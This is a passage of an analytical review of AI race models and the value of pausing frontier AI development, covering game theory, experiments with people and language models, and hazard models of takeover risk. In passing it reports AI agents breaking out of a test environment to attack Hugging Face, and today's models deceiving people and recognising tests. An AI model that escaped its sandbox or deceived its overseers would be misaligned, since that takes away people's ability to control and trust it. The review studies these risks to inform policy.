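With four firms, each would rather that nobody built AGI, since that is worth zero and building it first has an expected value of −20. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm is better off by 40 if it gets there first. The expected loss from doom is 60 whoever builds it, but the winner also has a 40 percent chance of a prize worth 100. Winning is therefore better than losing as long as there is some chance that AGI turns out to be safe, even if both are worse than nobody building it.

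Dziuda gives the same reason in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. She says a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it was in the market, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, uses a different model and reaches a similar conclusion, that the race stops only if developers have to bear the losses from ruin themselves.

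The table leaves out two things that a real firm would consider. First, dropping out might delay AGI and make the remaining firms more careful, which is a reason to stop. Second, a firm that believes it is more careful than its rivals has an extra reason to continue. If one of the four firms thought its own AGI had only a 50 percent chance of causing doom, being first would be worth 0 to it instead of −20. Several firms can believe they are more careful than their rivals, though not all of them can be right.

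UChicago Harris uses the result to explain why some AI executives warn about catastrophe and ask for regulation while still spending billions on the technology. A rule that binds every firm relieves each of the pressure to keep up, so a firm could want one for purely selfish reasons. This makes the executives' behavior consistent, but it doesn't show that they actually want regulation for this reason. An established firm might also want rules because they are harder for smaller competitors to meet.

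In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. The extra resources can make doom less likely when there are few firms, but they make it more likely when the market is above the critical size.

Timing is a plausible explanation. When AGI has positive expected value, a firm hurries partly because it wants the gains soon. In a well-funded industry, AGI will arrive soon anyway, so the firm can put more into safety. When AGI has negative expected value, a firm has reason to hold back, since this could delay a bad outcome. But if well-funded rivals are about to build AGI, holding back would delay it very little, so the firm puts more into speed instead.

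So a limit on computing power could help in a crowded market and do harm in a concentrated one. Which case applies depends on how likely doom is, how that likelihood changes with each additional competitor, and what firms stand to win. Nobody has good estimates of these, so we can't use the model to determine whether the handful of American frontier labs is above or below the critical size.

### People and language models play the race

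Fernández Domingos and Han tested the SAFE/UNSAFE game on people they recruited online. Participants played in pairs, and each was told to act as a company developing a technology. Before each choice, players could see both companies' progress, earnings, accumulated risk and previous moves. The main analysis covers 338 participants, 44 percent of them from South Africa.

Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, for an average of nine rounds. Playing SAFE moved a player forward 1 step, and playing UNSAFE moved them 1.5. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of the experiment's currency, or 50 in a tie, on top of their earnings from each round. A winner who had always played UNSAFE then faced a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing everything, depending on the group, and each SAFE round reduced that chance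 in proportion. The loser kept their small earnings from the rounds and faced no risk.

The table works out what a player could expect from these rules if neither player ever changed their move.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play SAFE | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both play UNSAFE | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Player UNSAFE, rival SAFE | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Player SAFE, rival UNSAFE | 5 | 5 | 5 |

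With a maximum risk of 10 percent there is no dilemma, because UNSAFE earns a player more whatever the other does, and two UNSAFE players do slightly better than two SAFE ones. At 60 and 90 percent, a player who is sure the other will stay SAFE earns most by staying SAFE too, but if the other goes UNSAFE, the SAFE player gets almost nothing. Trust matters more here than in the safeguard example, where a lab did better by not buying even when both other labs had bought.

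The researchers registered two main hypotheses before the experiment, and the data supported neither. They expected people to play SAFE more often at 90 percent risk than at 60 percent, but found no significant difference. They also expected a person's general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, to predict their choices, but it didn't. People often chose UNSAFE at every level of risk.

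This is also a problem for the theory. The researchers' evolutionary model resembles the one from 2019, and its main setting predicts 98 percent unsafe play when the maximum risk is 60 percent, but only 2 percent when it is 90 percent. They fit the data better by assuming that players experiment a lot and only weakly imitate success. That may well be true of people, but it makes the model's prediction much less sharp.

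The findings that support the idea of a race came from exploratory analysis, which the researchers had not planned in advance. The clearest is that players tended to follow their opponent. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just played SAFE, the odds of choosing UNSAFE were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played UNSAFE. A player who would otherwise choose UNSAFE half the time would then choose it about 65 percent of the time.

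The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices. After both players had played SAFE, those who were further ahead were less likely to switch to UNSAFE. But this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. When a player had just played UNSAFE and the opponent SAFE, the estimates point slightly the other way, with players who were further ahead more likely to play UNSAFE.

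The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it can show how people behave when they are competing, but not that competition makes them less careful.

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play the same two-player game. They collected 60 race histories from each of seven models and compared them with the human players' histories. Over the first five rounds, people chose UNSAFE 56 percent of the time, while the models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22 percent of the time, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent.

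The average rate of UNSAFE play can hide how a player responds to risk. Claude Opus 5 played UNSAFE almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent, which is roughly what two players who trusted each other should do, according to the table above. GPT-5.4-nano came much closer to the human average, but its play varied little with the level of risk.

It is unclear how well the seven models in the comparison understood the game, because the researchers ran their detailed comprehension test on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The seven models' choices also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. When the prompt described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of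 very cautious, the share of UNSAFE choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose UNSAFE 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent, so neither rate rose steadily with the number of players. But the payoffs and the length of the prompt also changed with the number of players, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk level, so the results don't show whether more firms make a race riskier and are not evidence for or against Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

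We can't infer much from either experiment about how often real labs cut corners. The players were individuals or language models in a short game, while a lab makes such decisions over months, with a board, lawyers and a reputation to consider. A setback in the game also affected only the player who had it, so no player's accident could harm anyone else. The most useful finding is probably that people responded to an opponent's unsafe move with one of their own, because labs could do the same even if they don't like risk.

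### When labs have enough reason to be safe

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their 2019 paper, describe their argument as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios. They start with a case in which competition does no damage. If markets worked well, and companies and customers knew exactly how much harm a product would cause, companies would invest the right amount in safety because customers would refuse to buy dangerous products or would pay less for them.

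The argument for a race therefore weakens when safety helps sell the product, as it does in Tsoy's model. Askell and colleagues doubt that customer pressure is enough for advanced AI. Customers can't inspect a complex model, just as passengers can't check an aircraft's software, and it is hard to explain why a neural network made a particular decision. Developers may also misjudge how safe their product is.

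Liability law and regulation can make up for some of this, because a company that has to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it even if customers never notice. But in 2019 it was uncertain who would be liable when an autonomous system hurt a member of the public. Microsoft, the paper's example of a company that noticed the gap, called for regulation that would require companies to invest in reducing the risks of facial recognition. Without such rules, a company that paid for safeguards against misuse might never recover the cost.

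A large lead also weakens the pressure. In the 2013 model, a team whose lead is at least as large as its rivals' enmity can be completely safe and still win. Askell and colleagues likewise argue that in a race with no finishing line, where companies compete to stay ahead, the leader gains less by trading safety for speed as its lead grows. Amodei's estimate that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart suggests that none of them holds such a lead for long.

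The pressure on labs depends partly on whether the race has an end. In the models above, there is one big prize, and a lab that comes second never gets another chance. Askell and colleagues considered it speculative that AI development would end this way. If it doesn't, a lab that loses a month can try to make it up with its next release, so a single delay hurts it less than it would in those models. Labs would still feel pressure to keep up, but it would be spread over many smaller contests.

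The models also assume that safety and speed compete for the same resources, which isn't always true. A lab that is short of chips but has plenty of money can hire more people to secure its systems without slowing its research. Or, as in Gan's model, it can get computing power for safety by using less to serve customers, rather than less for research. Some safety work also helps a product succeed. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the 2013 paper, one commenter argues that systems will need to be safe in at least some respects to be effective in the real world.

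This is most true of ordinary reliability. It is less true of safety work that takes time, such as testing a model for months before release, or that needs the same few researchers who would otherwise be making models more capable. A lab can't quickly resolve these conflicts between safety and speed or capability by spending more money, so the theoretical models fit them best.

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety:

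- they trust one another
- they have a lot to gain if everyone cooperates
- they lose little if they cooperate and the others don't
- they gain little by cheating
- they have a lot to lose if nobody cooperates

The last condition is compatible with the example of four firms that all had a great deal to lose and raced anyway. A large shared loss gives firms more reason to seek an agreement because it makes the agreement more valuable. But it doesn't make a firm slow down alone if that firm expects its rivals to continue, because the firm would still face most of the same danger and would give up its chance at the prize.

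How much a lab invests in safety then depends largely on what it expects other labs to do. Askell and colleagues treat companies as if they cared only about profit, but call this a kind of worst case that they don't find plausible, since the people who run and staff these companies also care about the effects of their work. They also warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling. A lab that would willingly be careful if its rivals were may cut corners because it expects them to, and they may expect the same of it.

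## How much risk does going slower remove?

In the race models, a lab that goes slower is safer by assumption. The case of a lab with no rivals, which can slow down without losing its lead or customers, helps show why this might be true. If the lab delays a powerful model by a year and spends that year learning how to control it, the learning makes the model safer, not the delay itself. In Gan's model, this learning adds to a stock of safety knowledge, and a slower lab has more of that knowledge by the time it reaches each new level of capability.

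Gan's scenario covers takeoff, a future period of very fast AI progress. It starts with the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, and ends with an AI that outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. Both milestones come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Its members' median estimates of when the Automated Coder will arrive range from 2027 to 2030.

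At full speed, the lab gets from the first milestone to the second in 18 months. The first half of the distance takes about 15 months and the second half only 3, because the lab's computing power doubles every six months and its own models speed up the research. Gan assigns three quarters of the total hazard to those last three months.

### State hazard and step hazard

The hazard at any moment has two parts. The first, state hazard, is the danger per month of having a model of a given capability. For example, an agent might break out of a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, and the longer a lab runs such a model, the more likely this is to happen.

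Step hazard is the danger per unit of new capability. It comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. The AI Futures Project wants labs to prepare for one such case, a training run that produces a model more capable than anyone expected.

Gan combines the two hazards with safety knowledge in one equation:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S)

Here λ is the hazard per month. F is the lab's capability, on a scale from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second, and v is how much capability the lab gains per month. h(F) and k(F) are the state hazard and the step hazard before any safety work. S is safety knowledge, scaled so that adding about 0.69 to it halves both hazards.

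Suppose a lab takes twice as long to make the same progress. Its step hazard per month halves but lasts for twice as many months, so the total stays the same. Its state hazard per month doesn't fall, so that total doubles. A lab that slows down without learning anything therefore faces more risk overall than if it had kept its original pace.

Learning can reverse this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a lab's current model has a state hazard of 0.01 a month, and the step to its next model adds 0.12 in total. If the lab takes six months over the step, the accumulated hazard is 0.06 + 0.12 = 0.18. If it takes twelve months and learns nothing, the total is 0.24. But if the lab first waits six months, and its safety research in that time halves both hazards, it accumulates at most 0.06 while waiting and 0.09 during a six-month step. The total is then at most 0.15, lower than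 the 0.18 from starting the step immediately.

### What a month of delay is worth

The value of a month is how much one more month of delay lowers the accumulated hazard. For a short pause, Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives it as

value of a month = (safety yield × hazard still ahead) − hazard of waiting.

The safety yield is how much safety knowledge the lab gains per month. That knowledge reduces all the hazard still ahead, so a month of research removes more risk when most of the hazard is yet to come. The hazard of waiting is the state hazard of the model the lab already has.

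In Gan's main scenario, the yield is 0.086 a month, so each month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. At the start of the takeoff period, the accumulated hazard still ahead is 1.386, and waiting adds 0.0024 a month. A one-month pause at that point therefore reduces the accumulated hazard by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.0024, or about 0.117, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 72 percent.

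### A 12-month pause

Now suppose the lab pauses for a year at the first milestone. It continues its usual safety research, then develops at the same pace as it would have without the pause. The calculation has three steps.

1. At full speed, the accumulated hazard is 1.386, which is a catastrophe probability of 75 percent.
2. A year of safety research multiplies this hazard by 0.356, which leaves 0.493.
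3. During the pause, the lab still has its current model. This adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511.

An accumulated hazard of 0.511 corresponds to a 40 percent probability of catastrophe. Waiting adds little hazard because the first model is nearly harmless compared with later ones. By the end of a full-speed takeoff, the hazard is 1.20 a month, about 250 times its starting level.

Gan assumed, rather than found, that a year's pause nearly halves the risk, choosing the safety yield so that the pause would lower the lab's risk from 75 to 40 percent. Both figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" and said that it was highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe.

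The 40 percent figure is an estimate for a system in which independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government sets a limit, not for a pause. Companies would slow down, but they could also use safer, less efficient methods, spend more on monitoring, or withdraw a model that misbehaved. Gan attributes the entire improvement to a year of learning. If half of the fall in accumulated hazard came from the other measures, the year of learning alone would leave the risk at about 61 percent.

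The scenario also leaves out any danger after the second milestone. Gan's reason is that a highly capable AI that is still under control could help make its successors safe. Without this assumption, the full-speed lab would face a roughly 45 percent chance of catastrophe in the month after it finished, because the state hazard of its final model is about 0.6 a month.

A pause frees the 50 percent of the lab's computing power that normally goes into capability research, so what the lab does during the pause matters nearly as much as whether it pauses. The table uses Gan's formulas to compare three choices for the same 12 months.

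| Use of computing power during the pause | Speed of safety learning | Catastrophe probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All of it serves customers | Half the usual speed | 57% |
| Safety research keeps its usual 5 percent | Usual speed | 40% |
| Safety research also gets the 50 percent from capability research | 2.16 times the usual speed | 15% |

The first row resembles the simplest proposal from the AI Futures Project, a pause in which companies must use all their computing power to serve customers. That rule would be easy to check, and companies would keep earning money. But in Gan's model, it gives up more than half of the possible reduction in risk. Learning doesn't stop completely because the labs would still learn something from studying the models that customers use.

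The last row also assumes that learning which needs dedicated computing power, half of the usual total, grows with the square root of the safety share. If safety research is short of good ideas or experienced people rather than chips, the extra computing power would achieve less.

### Slower research instead of a pause

A lab could also continue its capability research with fewer chips, though this delays progress only a little. If it halves the share of its chips used for research from 50 to 25 percent, it gets through the takeoff period in 22.1 months instead of 18.

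There are two reasons for this. First, research speed in the model rises with the square root of computing power, so half the chips give about 71 percent of the speed. Second, the lab's total computing power doubles every six months, so six months into the takeoff period, a quarter of the lab's chips provides as much computing power as half did at the start.

Gan's formula for the length of the takeoff period, T, in months, at a research share of x percent is

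2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

With x = 50, the right side is 2.83 and T is 18. With x = 25, the right side is 3.59 and T is 22.1.

The four-month delay lowers the catastrophe probability from 75 to about 66 percent. To delay the end of the takeoff period by a full year, the lab would have to cut its research share to 7.7 percent, which would lower its catastrophe probability to 47 percent. A year's pause at the start, with the same share for safety research, would lower it further, to 40 percent.

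The two delays give the lab its extra time at different points. A lab that pauses at the start gains a full year of additional knowledge before it takes any further step, and its model is nearly harmless while it waits. A lab that slows its research gains the time gradually, so it takes its early steps with little additional knowledge and spends more months with stronger models. A month gained by slowing research is therefore worth less, about 0.083 at the full-speed research share, compared with 0.117 for a pause at the start.

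### Is it better to slow down early or late?

A month's pause is worth less as the lab advances. Less hazard remains ahead for new knowledge to reduce, and waiting gets more dangerous because the lab already has a stronger model. According to Gan, if safety research keeps its usual 5 percent share, a pause starts to add more hazard than it removes just before month 16 of the 18.

Suppose the lab takes its year-long pause halfway through the capability range, at about month 15. Under Gan's formulas, the lab has accumulated a hazard of 0.35 by then. The pause adds 0.40, because the hazard of waiting is now more than 20 times what it was at the start, and the remaining development adds 0.37. The total of about 1.12 corresponds to a 67 percent probability of catastrophe. The same pause at the start would have brought that probability down to 40 percent.

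The AI Futures Project takes the opposite view and cares most about slowing down late. It argues that by then the risk of going too fast is greater and the lab has smarter AIs that can do safety research, so each extra month is much more valuable.

Gan's main scenario rules out this second advantage by assumption. In it, the lab's models make capability research ten times as fast by the end of the takeoff period but don't speed up safety research at all. AI seems unlikely to help so much with one kind of research and not with the other.

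In a variation, Gan lets the safety yield triple over the takeoff period. A year's pause that moves research computing power to safety still works best at the start. Waiting is better only if knowledge from weaker models also loses much of its value when the lab applies it to stronger ones. If the yield triples and half of the early knowledge is lost along the way, the best time to pause is at about month 9. Even then, choosing the right time only lowers the catastrophe probability from 30 percent to 27.

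If AI made safety research ten times as fast instead of three times, the case for slowing down late would be stronger. The AI Futures Project and Gan therefore disagree mainly about how much the safety yield will rise and whether lessons from early models will still apply to later ones. A lab could pause both at the start and later, but each pause would have to be worth the delay.

### Estimates by Greenblatt and Amodei

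Others have also judged what extra time is worth. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five situations that differ in how much political will there is to prevent an AI takeover. The situations with less political will also have less time for safety work.

| Plan | Who supports safety work | Time for it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years |
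| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months, from its lead over competitors |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | No dedicated period |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay the creation of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, as long a delay as in Greenblatt's Plan A. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction.

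Greenblatt's risk estimates of 75 percent and 7 percent correspond to accumulated hazards of 1.386 and about 0.073. If ten years of safety research explained the whole difference, each month would remove about 2.4 percent of the remaining hazard on average, compared with 8.3 percent under Gan's safety yield. At Gan's rate, waiting ten years at the first milestone would leave a catastrophe probability of about 3 percent, nearly all of it from the waiting itself.

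This doesn't mean that Greenblatt expects slower progress in the first year. Safety researchers might solve the easier problems first, so that the tenth year adds much less than the first, or some of the risk might remain however long they work. Besides more time, Plan A also has international cooperation, heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled takeoff. If these account for part of the lower risk, each month of research contributes even less than 2.4 percent.

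Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project both give 75 percent for the worst case, but their agreement is weak evidence for that figure. The AI Futures Project uses Greenblatt's plan labels when it refers to its own risk estimates, so the two estimates are probably not independent.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided that developers use the time to improve alignment (getting AI to do what its developers intend). He gives no probability with or without the delay.

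Amodei argues that extra time is more useful now than it was in 2023, when people first called for a pause. He thought a pause made little sense then because nobody could have used the time well. Models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent, so studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can learn from them.

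In Gan's terms, Amodei thinks the safety yield was close to zero in 2023 and is now high. That is plausible, and it is a reason to expect some benefit from delay. But we can't infer from it whether a month of research removes 8 percent of the later hazard or 1 percent. The same argument could also support waiting longer before slowing down, if researchers will learn more from next year's models than from this year's.

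### What if safety research is less productive?

None of these sources has measured how fast safety knowledge reduces danger. Gan says so and treats the safety yield as the main unknown in any plan to slow down.

The amount of risk that going slower removes would be hard to measure. No AI catastrophe has happened, so researchers can't count how many their work prevented. They can measure how often a model misbehaves in tests, and whether a new training method makes this rarer. But a method that halves the misbehaviour of today's models may do much less for a model capable enough to recognise the tests. Gan's main scenario assumes that all the knowledge from the first model still applies to the last one. If only half of it does, the most favourable year-long pause, with research computing power moved to safety, leaves a catastrophe probability of about 31 percent instead of 15 percent.

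The next table shows how much the answer depends on the yield. It repeats the earlier calculation with the lab's usual safety research and a pause at the first milestone, and keeps the full-speed risk at 75 percent.

| Length of the pause | Gan's yield | Half that yield | Zero yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 6 months | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| 12 months | 40% | 57% | 76% |
| 24 months | 18% | 41% | 76% |

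At half the yield, a year of research multiplies the later hazard by 0.60 instead of 0.36. This reduces the later hazard to 0.827, and waiting adds 0.022, so the total is 0.849 and the probability of catastrophe is 57 percent. The lab would have to pause for about two years to get the benefit of one year at the full yield.

At a yield of zero, the pause removes no risk and adds 12 months of state hazard, or about 0.028, which raises the probability of catastrophe from 75.0 to 75.7 percent. The increase is small only because the first model is nearly harmless.

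Halving Gan's yield lengthens the delay a lab needs to reduce its risk to 40 percent, so a low yield doesn't automatically mean that a lab should delay less. If the yield is zero, no delay is long enough, and the lab would have to reduce the danger another way or not build the more capable models.

The table holds the risk at full speed constant, but that risk might vary. A lab also does safety research while it develops new models, so if that research is less productive, developing at full speed is more dangerous too. Gan reports results in which the models are equally dangerous before any safety work and only the yield of that work changes. The first two rows below extend his formulas to lower yields.

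| Safety yield compared with the main scenario | Full speed | After a 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Half | 94% | 81% |
| Three quarters | 86% | 60% |
| The same | 75% | 40% |
| One and a quarter times | 63% | 25% |
| Twice | 32% | 6% |

By this calculation, a year's pause at half the yield lowers the catastrophe probability by only 13 percentage points, and leaves it higher than it would have been at full speed with Gan's yield. The first table is better for someone who trusts the 75 percent as a forecast, and the second for someone who has a view about how dangerous the models would be without safety work and wants to know how much the research helps.

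A delay also removes fewer percentage points of risk if the starting risk is lower, and many people put it much lower than 75 percent. Gan cites a forecasting group that gave a 25 percent chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for similar outcomes. These estimates aren't conditional on a full-speed takeoff, so they aren't directly comparable with his. If a year's pause still cut the accumulated hazard in the same proportion, it would lower a risk of 25 percent to about 10, and a risk of 10 percent to about 4. Those are reductions of about 15 and 6 points, compared with 35 from a starting risk of 75 percent.

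A government that wants to limit both danger and delay faces the same uncertainty. Suppose it promises that the hazard will never exceed about 0.049 a month and that no milestone will arrive more than a year late. In Gan's scenario, the final model's state hazard is 57 times this limit before any safety work, so the lab has to halve it almost six times. If the lab puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months altogether. The lab has 30 months (18 at full speed plus the year's delay), so the government may be able to keep both promises.

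At half the main scenario's yield, the halvings take more than 34 months, and no plan lets the lab keep both promises. The yield must be at least 57 percent of the main scenario's, and the real requirement is higher because that figure leaves no computing power for developing the models. Gan constructs a plan that lets the lab keep both promises at 69 percent. The lab spends the first year entirely on safety research, then divides its computing power between capability and safety. Customers get no computing power until the takeoff period ends.

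## What does delay cost, and when does it fail to make AI safer?

In Gan's main scenario, a one-year pause lowers the risk because safety research continues as usual, the lab's existing model is nearly harmless during the pause, and the lab later resumes at its old pace. Opponents of delay dispute all three assumptions. They also argue that delay does harm even when it lowers the risk, because cures and higher incomes arrive later and some people die before then.

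### Does safety research need stronger models?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that safety researchers will learn fastest once AGI exists, because they can then test it under controlled conditions and get its help with the research, instead of studying only its weaker predecessors. He expects very fast progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. A month of delay in the first weeks or months after AGI would therefore improve safety more than a month of delay now, so he suggests getting to AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it widely.

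Whether this is wise depends on when the danger begins. In Bostrom's calculations, a catastrophe can happen only at deployment, so a lab can study an undeployed AGI for a year without any risk from the AGI itself. In Gan's model, just having the system is dangerous. At the final model's state hazard, the first month of Bostrom's pause would carry a 45 percent chance of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence for Gan's assumption, because OpenAI's agents launched it from inside a test environment.

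There is also some evidence that better models speed up safety research. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, describes an Anthropic experiment that involved proposing and testing hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety. Over similar periods of 5 to 7 days, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent and two human researchers improved it by 23 percent.

That comparison was with two people on one problem, and Anthropic was testing its own product. The problem also had a measurable result. It is much harder to measure whether a model would behave well when nobody is checking. The Institute for Progress warns that AI's gains on tasks with checkable answers may not carry over to messier ones.

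Even a stronger result wouldn't settle whether to delay. If today's models can already do useful safety research, a lab could pause now and use them for that research. The Institute for Progress also reports that Anthropic's models outperform people at a task that speeds up AI training, so stronger models would help capability research too.

### Overhang

An overhang is a stock of computing power and better algorithms that builds up while development is paused and allows a faster jump afterwards. Bostrom thinks such a jump could be riskier than steady progress, partly because people would have no chance to get used to the systems in between.

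Gan's figure of 40 percent for a year's pause omits the overhang because he holds the lab's computing power constant during the pause. Elsewhere in his model, computing power doubles every six months whatever the lab does. At that rate, the lab would have four times as much computing power after a year's pause, and its research would go twice as fast as when it stopped. The table applies his formulas with computing power fixed and with it growing.

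| | Length of the takeoff period after any pause | Months from the start to the second milestone | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 18 months | 18 | 75% |
| 12-month pause, computing power frozen | 18 months | 30 | 40% |
| 12-month pause, computing power keeps growing | 11.2 months | 23.2 | 52% |

With the overhang, a year's pause delays the second milestone by only about five months. The pause still removes 23 percentage points of risk, compared with 35 without the overhang. The overhang could shrink the reduction in risk by more than this, since Gan's step hazard doesn't account for how suddenly a given gain in capability comes.

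A lab can avoid the jump by also limiting its speed after the pause. If it resumed with 12.5 percent of its computing power going to research instead of the usual 50, it would have as much computing power for research as in the frozen case and would take the full 18 months. The rest could serve customers or go to safety research. So the overhang is mainly an objection to a pause that ends with no limit on speed. Algorithmic progress is harder to limit, because nobody can ration ideas that outside researchers published during the pause.

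### Dangers that already exist

Pausing development doesn't remove the models a lab already has. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the hazard depends on how far the most capable model exceeds a safety threshold, which rises steadily as research and institutions improve. If the leader's model is already above the threshold when the leader pauses, the danger continues until the threshold rises to the model's level.

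A leader whose capability is ahead of safety still risks catastrophe while it pauses, but less than if it continued. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose safety advances at half the top speed of capability, and the leader's capability is ahead of safety by one year's progress at top speed. Suppose also that the hazard of catastrophe is 10 percent a year at that gap and changes in proportion to the gap. If the leader pauses, safety catches up in two years, and the accumulated hazard is 0.1, or a catastrophe probability of about 10 percent. If the leader continues at top speed for those two years, the gap doubles and the probability is about 26 percent.

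However, Gan gives a case in which slower development always adds risk. In this case, every level of capability has the same state hazard, there is no step hazard, and safety knowledge grows at a constant rate per month. The lab learns about safety at the same rate however fast it develops AI, so going slower only keeps it in danger for longer. This result depends on the danger ending when the lab reaches the last milestone. If the danger continues after that, arriving sooner doesn't shorten the lab's exposure to it.

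### When faster growth lowers total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make a similar argument about technology as a whole. They consider the hazard of human extinction, or of an equally complete and permanent loss, from human activity. Suppose first that this hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. The total risk is then the hazard at each level of technology, multiplied by the time spent there and added up over all levels. Written as an integral, with A for the level of technology and δ(A) for the hazard at that level, it is

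X = ∫ δ(A) / (speed of progress at A) dA.

Speed appears only in the denominator, so faster progress means less total risk. If three stages of technology carry hazards of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 percent a year and each lasts 50 years, the accumulated hazard is 0.25, which gives a 22 percent chance of catastrophe. If each lasts 25 years, the chance is 12 percent. People living through the faster change would see the danger rise sooner and might think they had made things worse.

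In the paper's example, the hazard is 0.1 percent a year and the economy grows by 2 percent a year. Jumping ahead ten years raises the chance of long-run survival from about 65 percent to 65.7 percent, because society skips ten years of risk. If technology stopped for good, the hazard would stay above zero forever and a catastrophe would eventually be certain.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard can rise with technology at first and later fall, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". It can fall because richer societies give up more consumption for safety. As people consume more, an extra unit of consumption matters less to them relative to staying alive. Society can survive in the long run only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough. Otherwise the hazard never falls fast enough, and catastrophe is certain however fast technology advances.

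A 2025 version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner concludes that risk is typically lowest at a positive growth rate, which may easily be high. This is a good argument against permanent stagnation but a much weaker one against slowing frontier AI for a year or two.

One reason is that the result requires everything that affects the hazard to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample themselves, in which technology makes the world more dangerous while a separate set of safety tools improves over time at a fixed rate, however fast technology grows. Suppose the hazard starts at 5 percent a year and rises in proportion to technology, while the tools divide it by (1 + t)², where t is the time in years. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the total chance of catastrophe is about 10 percent. With an exponent of 0.9 it is 39 percent, and with an exponent of 1 or more catastrophe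 is certain. Faster technology is worse here because safety doesn't keep up, which is also the argument for pacing.

The argument also changes if the danger comes from introducing new technologies rather than from having them. If the hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ, doubling the speed multiplies the total risk by 2 to the power ζ − 1, because it also halves the time taken. With ζ = 1, each new technology carries the same risk at any speed, so going faster doesn't change the total. With ζ = 2, doubling the speed doubles the risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a newer version of the paper, which includes the concession that faster growth raises this kind of risk when the hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation.

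*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reverses the original argument by assuming that scientific progress brings on a more dangerous period. Speeding up science by a year then adds a year of danger, and it lowers the overall risk of extinction only if the better science also reduces the annual risk by about 2 percent.

Finally, the Kuznets curve comes from a planner weighing everyone's safety against everyone's consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that faster progress can raise the risk when policy fails badly enough, and competition among labs that ignore most of the public's losses may be such a failure.

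### Growth, income and gradual adoption

Trammell and Aschenbrenner question whether growth and survival conflict. Other economists assume they do and ask how much risk the growth is worth. In Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), as Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction.

An example shows how such a choice works. Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year, with a 1 percent yearly hazard of extinction, and that people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

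10 percent × the value of a year's consumption > 1 percent × the value of a year of life.

The planner should therefore stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. That ratio rises as people get richer, at a rate that depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value.

| Value of each further doubling of consumption | Best time to run the AI | Consumption at the end | Accumulated risk of extinction |
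|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the last doubling | 40 years | 55 times as high | 33% |
| Half as much as the last doubling | 4.5 years | 1.6 times as high | 4% |

The extinction risk that the best policy accepts drops from one in three to less than one in twenty depending on how much people are assumed to enjoy being very rich. Bostrom also reports that Jones's result is highly sensitive to this assumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds the same dividing line in a different model. When extra consumption loses value faster than in the first row, a planner accepts very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

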